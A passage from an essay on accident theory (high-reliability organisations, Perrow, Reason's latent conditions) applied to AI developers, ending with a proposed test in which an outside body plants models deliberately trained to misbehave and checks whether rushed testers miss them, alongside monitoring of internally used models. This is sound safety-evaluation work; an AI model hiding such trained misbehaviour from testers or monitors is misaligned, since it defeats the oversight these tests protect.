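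Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories by considering how organisations change over time. A reliable organisation may gradually depart from its written procedures as staff find more efficient ways to work. This usually does no harm until an emergency requires close coordination that staff no longer know how to provide. On this account, the high-reliability researchers describe how organisations resist the drift, and Perrow describes what can happen once it has gone too far. The reconciliation is plausible, but it makes the theories even harder to test against each other, because after an accident a defender of high-reliability theory can always say that the organisation had stopped being reliable.

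AI developers may also be unable to copy the best engineering practice. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a physicist whose colleagues built missile guidance systems explains that such engineers know exactly what their product should do in every situation they care about. Nobody could specify this for an AI system meant to found and run an innovative company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

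The physicist still considers this kind of practice the minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and suggests that a specification might cover the AI's motives instead of its actions, though nobody yet knows how to write one. The physicist adds that the obstacles are also organisational, because AI companies seem to lack the culture, the time and, mostly, even the desire for such work.

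### Latent conditions where nothing went wrong

Every organisation has weaknesses, so an investigator who looks for latent conditions after an accident will almost certainly find some. Reason himself warned about this with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Paries in *Revisiting the Swiss Cheese Model of Accidents* (2006), a report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Organisations that never have an accident have latent conditions too, so finding a latent condition after an accident doesn't show that it made the difference.

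Fermi's reactor is a good illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares write that General Leslie Groves, who directed the atomic bomb project, had ordered a building for the experiment outside the city, but construction fell behind. The physicist Arthur Compton avoided asking the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse. If the reactor had melted down, an inquiry would have correctly found a late building, an evaded approval, untrained labour and wartime haste, but all four were also present on the actual day, when nothing went wrong.

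Accident reports can show how often a condition precedes accidents, but not how common it is among organisations that have none. Suppose that investigators find rushed testing before 95% of accidents. If 90% of organisations without accidents also rush their tests, learning that an organisation does so raises the odds of an accident by only about 6%. If 30% of them do, the odds more than triple.

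Reason's earlier version of the idea is easier to test. He compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that a person carries without being ill. SAFTENG's *Safety Thought of the Week… LATENT ORGANIZATIONAL failures and accident causation* summarises his view that every system has some pathogens, but that an accident becomes more likely as their number grows. Researchers could check this by counting the pathogens before any accident happens, although a simple count would give a misfiled form the same weight as a disabled alarm.

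Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, cites comparisons of organisational measures in which written safety policies, record-keeping and incident investigations achieved little, while support from upper management was among the measures that helped. These findings presumably concern ordinary workplace safety more than catastrophes. But they show that it is too vague to say that organisation matters, because some organisational measures seem to work and others don't.

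A useful claim about an AI company would name the condition in advance, connect it to a particular safeguard and allow comparison between organisations. For example, one could predict that when testers get less than half the time they asked for, they will miss at least twice as many dangerous behaviours. A test of this prediction could go as follows:

1. Before each release, the testers state how much time they need, and an outside body records how much they get.
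2. The outside body gives them some models that it has deliberately trained to misbehave in known ways, without telling them which.
3. It counts how many of these problems the testers miss.
4. It compares rushed and unrushed tests, both between companies and within each company, using problems of similar difficulty.

If rushed testers missed 11% of the problems and the others missed 10%, the prediction would be wrong, even if many accident reports had listed haste as a cause. If the rushed testers missed 30% instead, the outside body would have found a latent condition before it harmed anyone. Comparisons within a company are important because there are few leading developers, and those that give testers more time may also hire better testers.

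This would still concern only one safeguard. To show a common cause, the outside body would have to test another safeguard, such as the monitoring of models the company uses internally, over the same periods and find that both got worse together. Haste might ruin the testing but leave the monitoring unaffected, in which case the product rule would be less misleading for that pair of layers than Reason's argument suggests.
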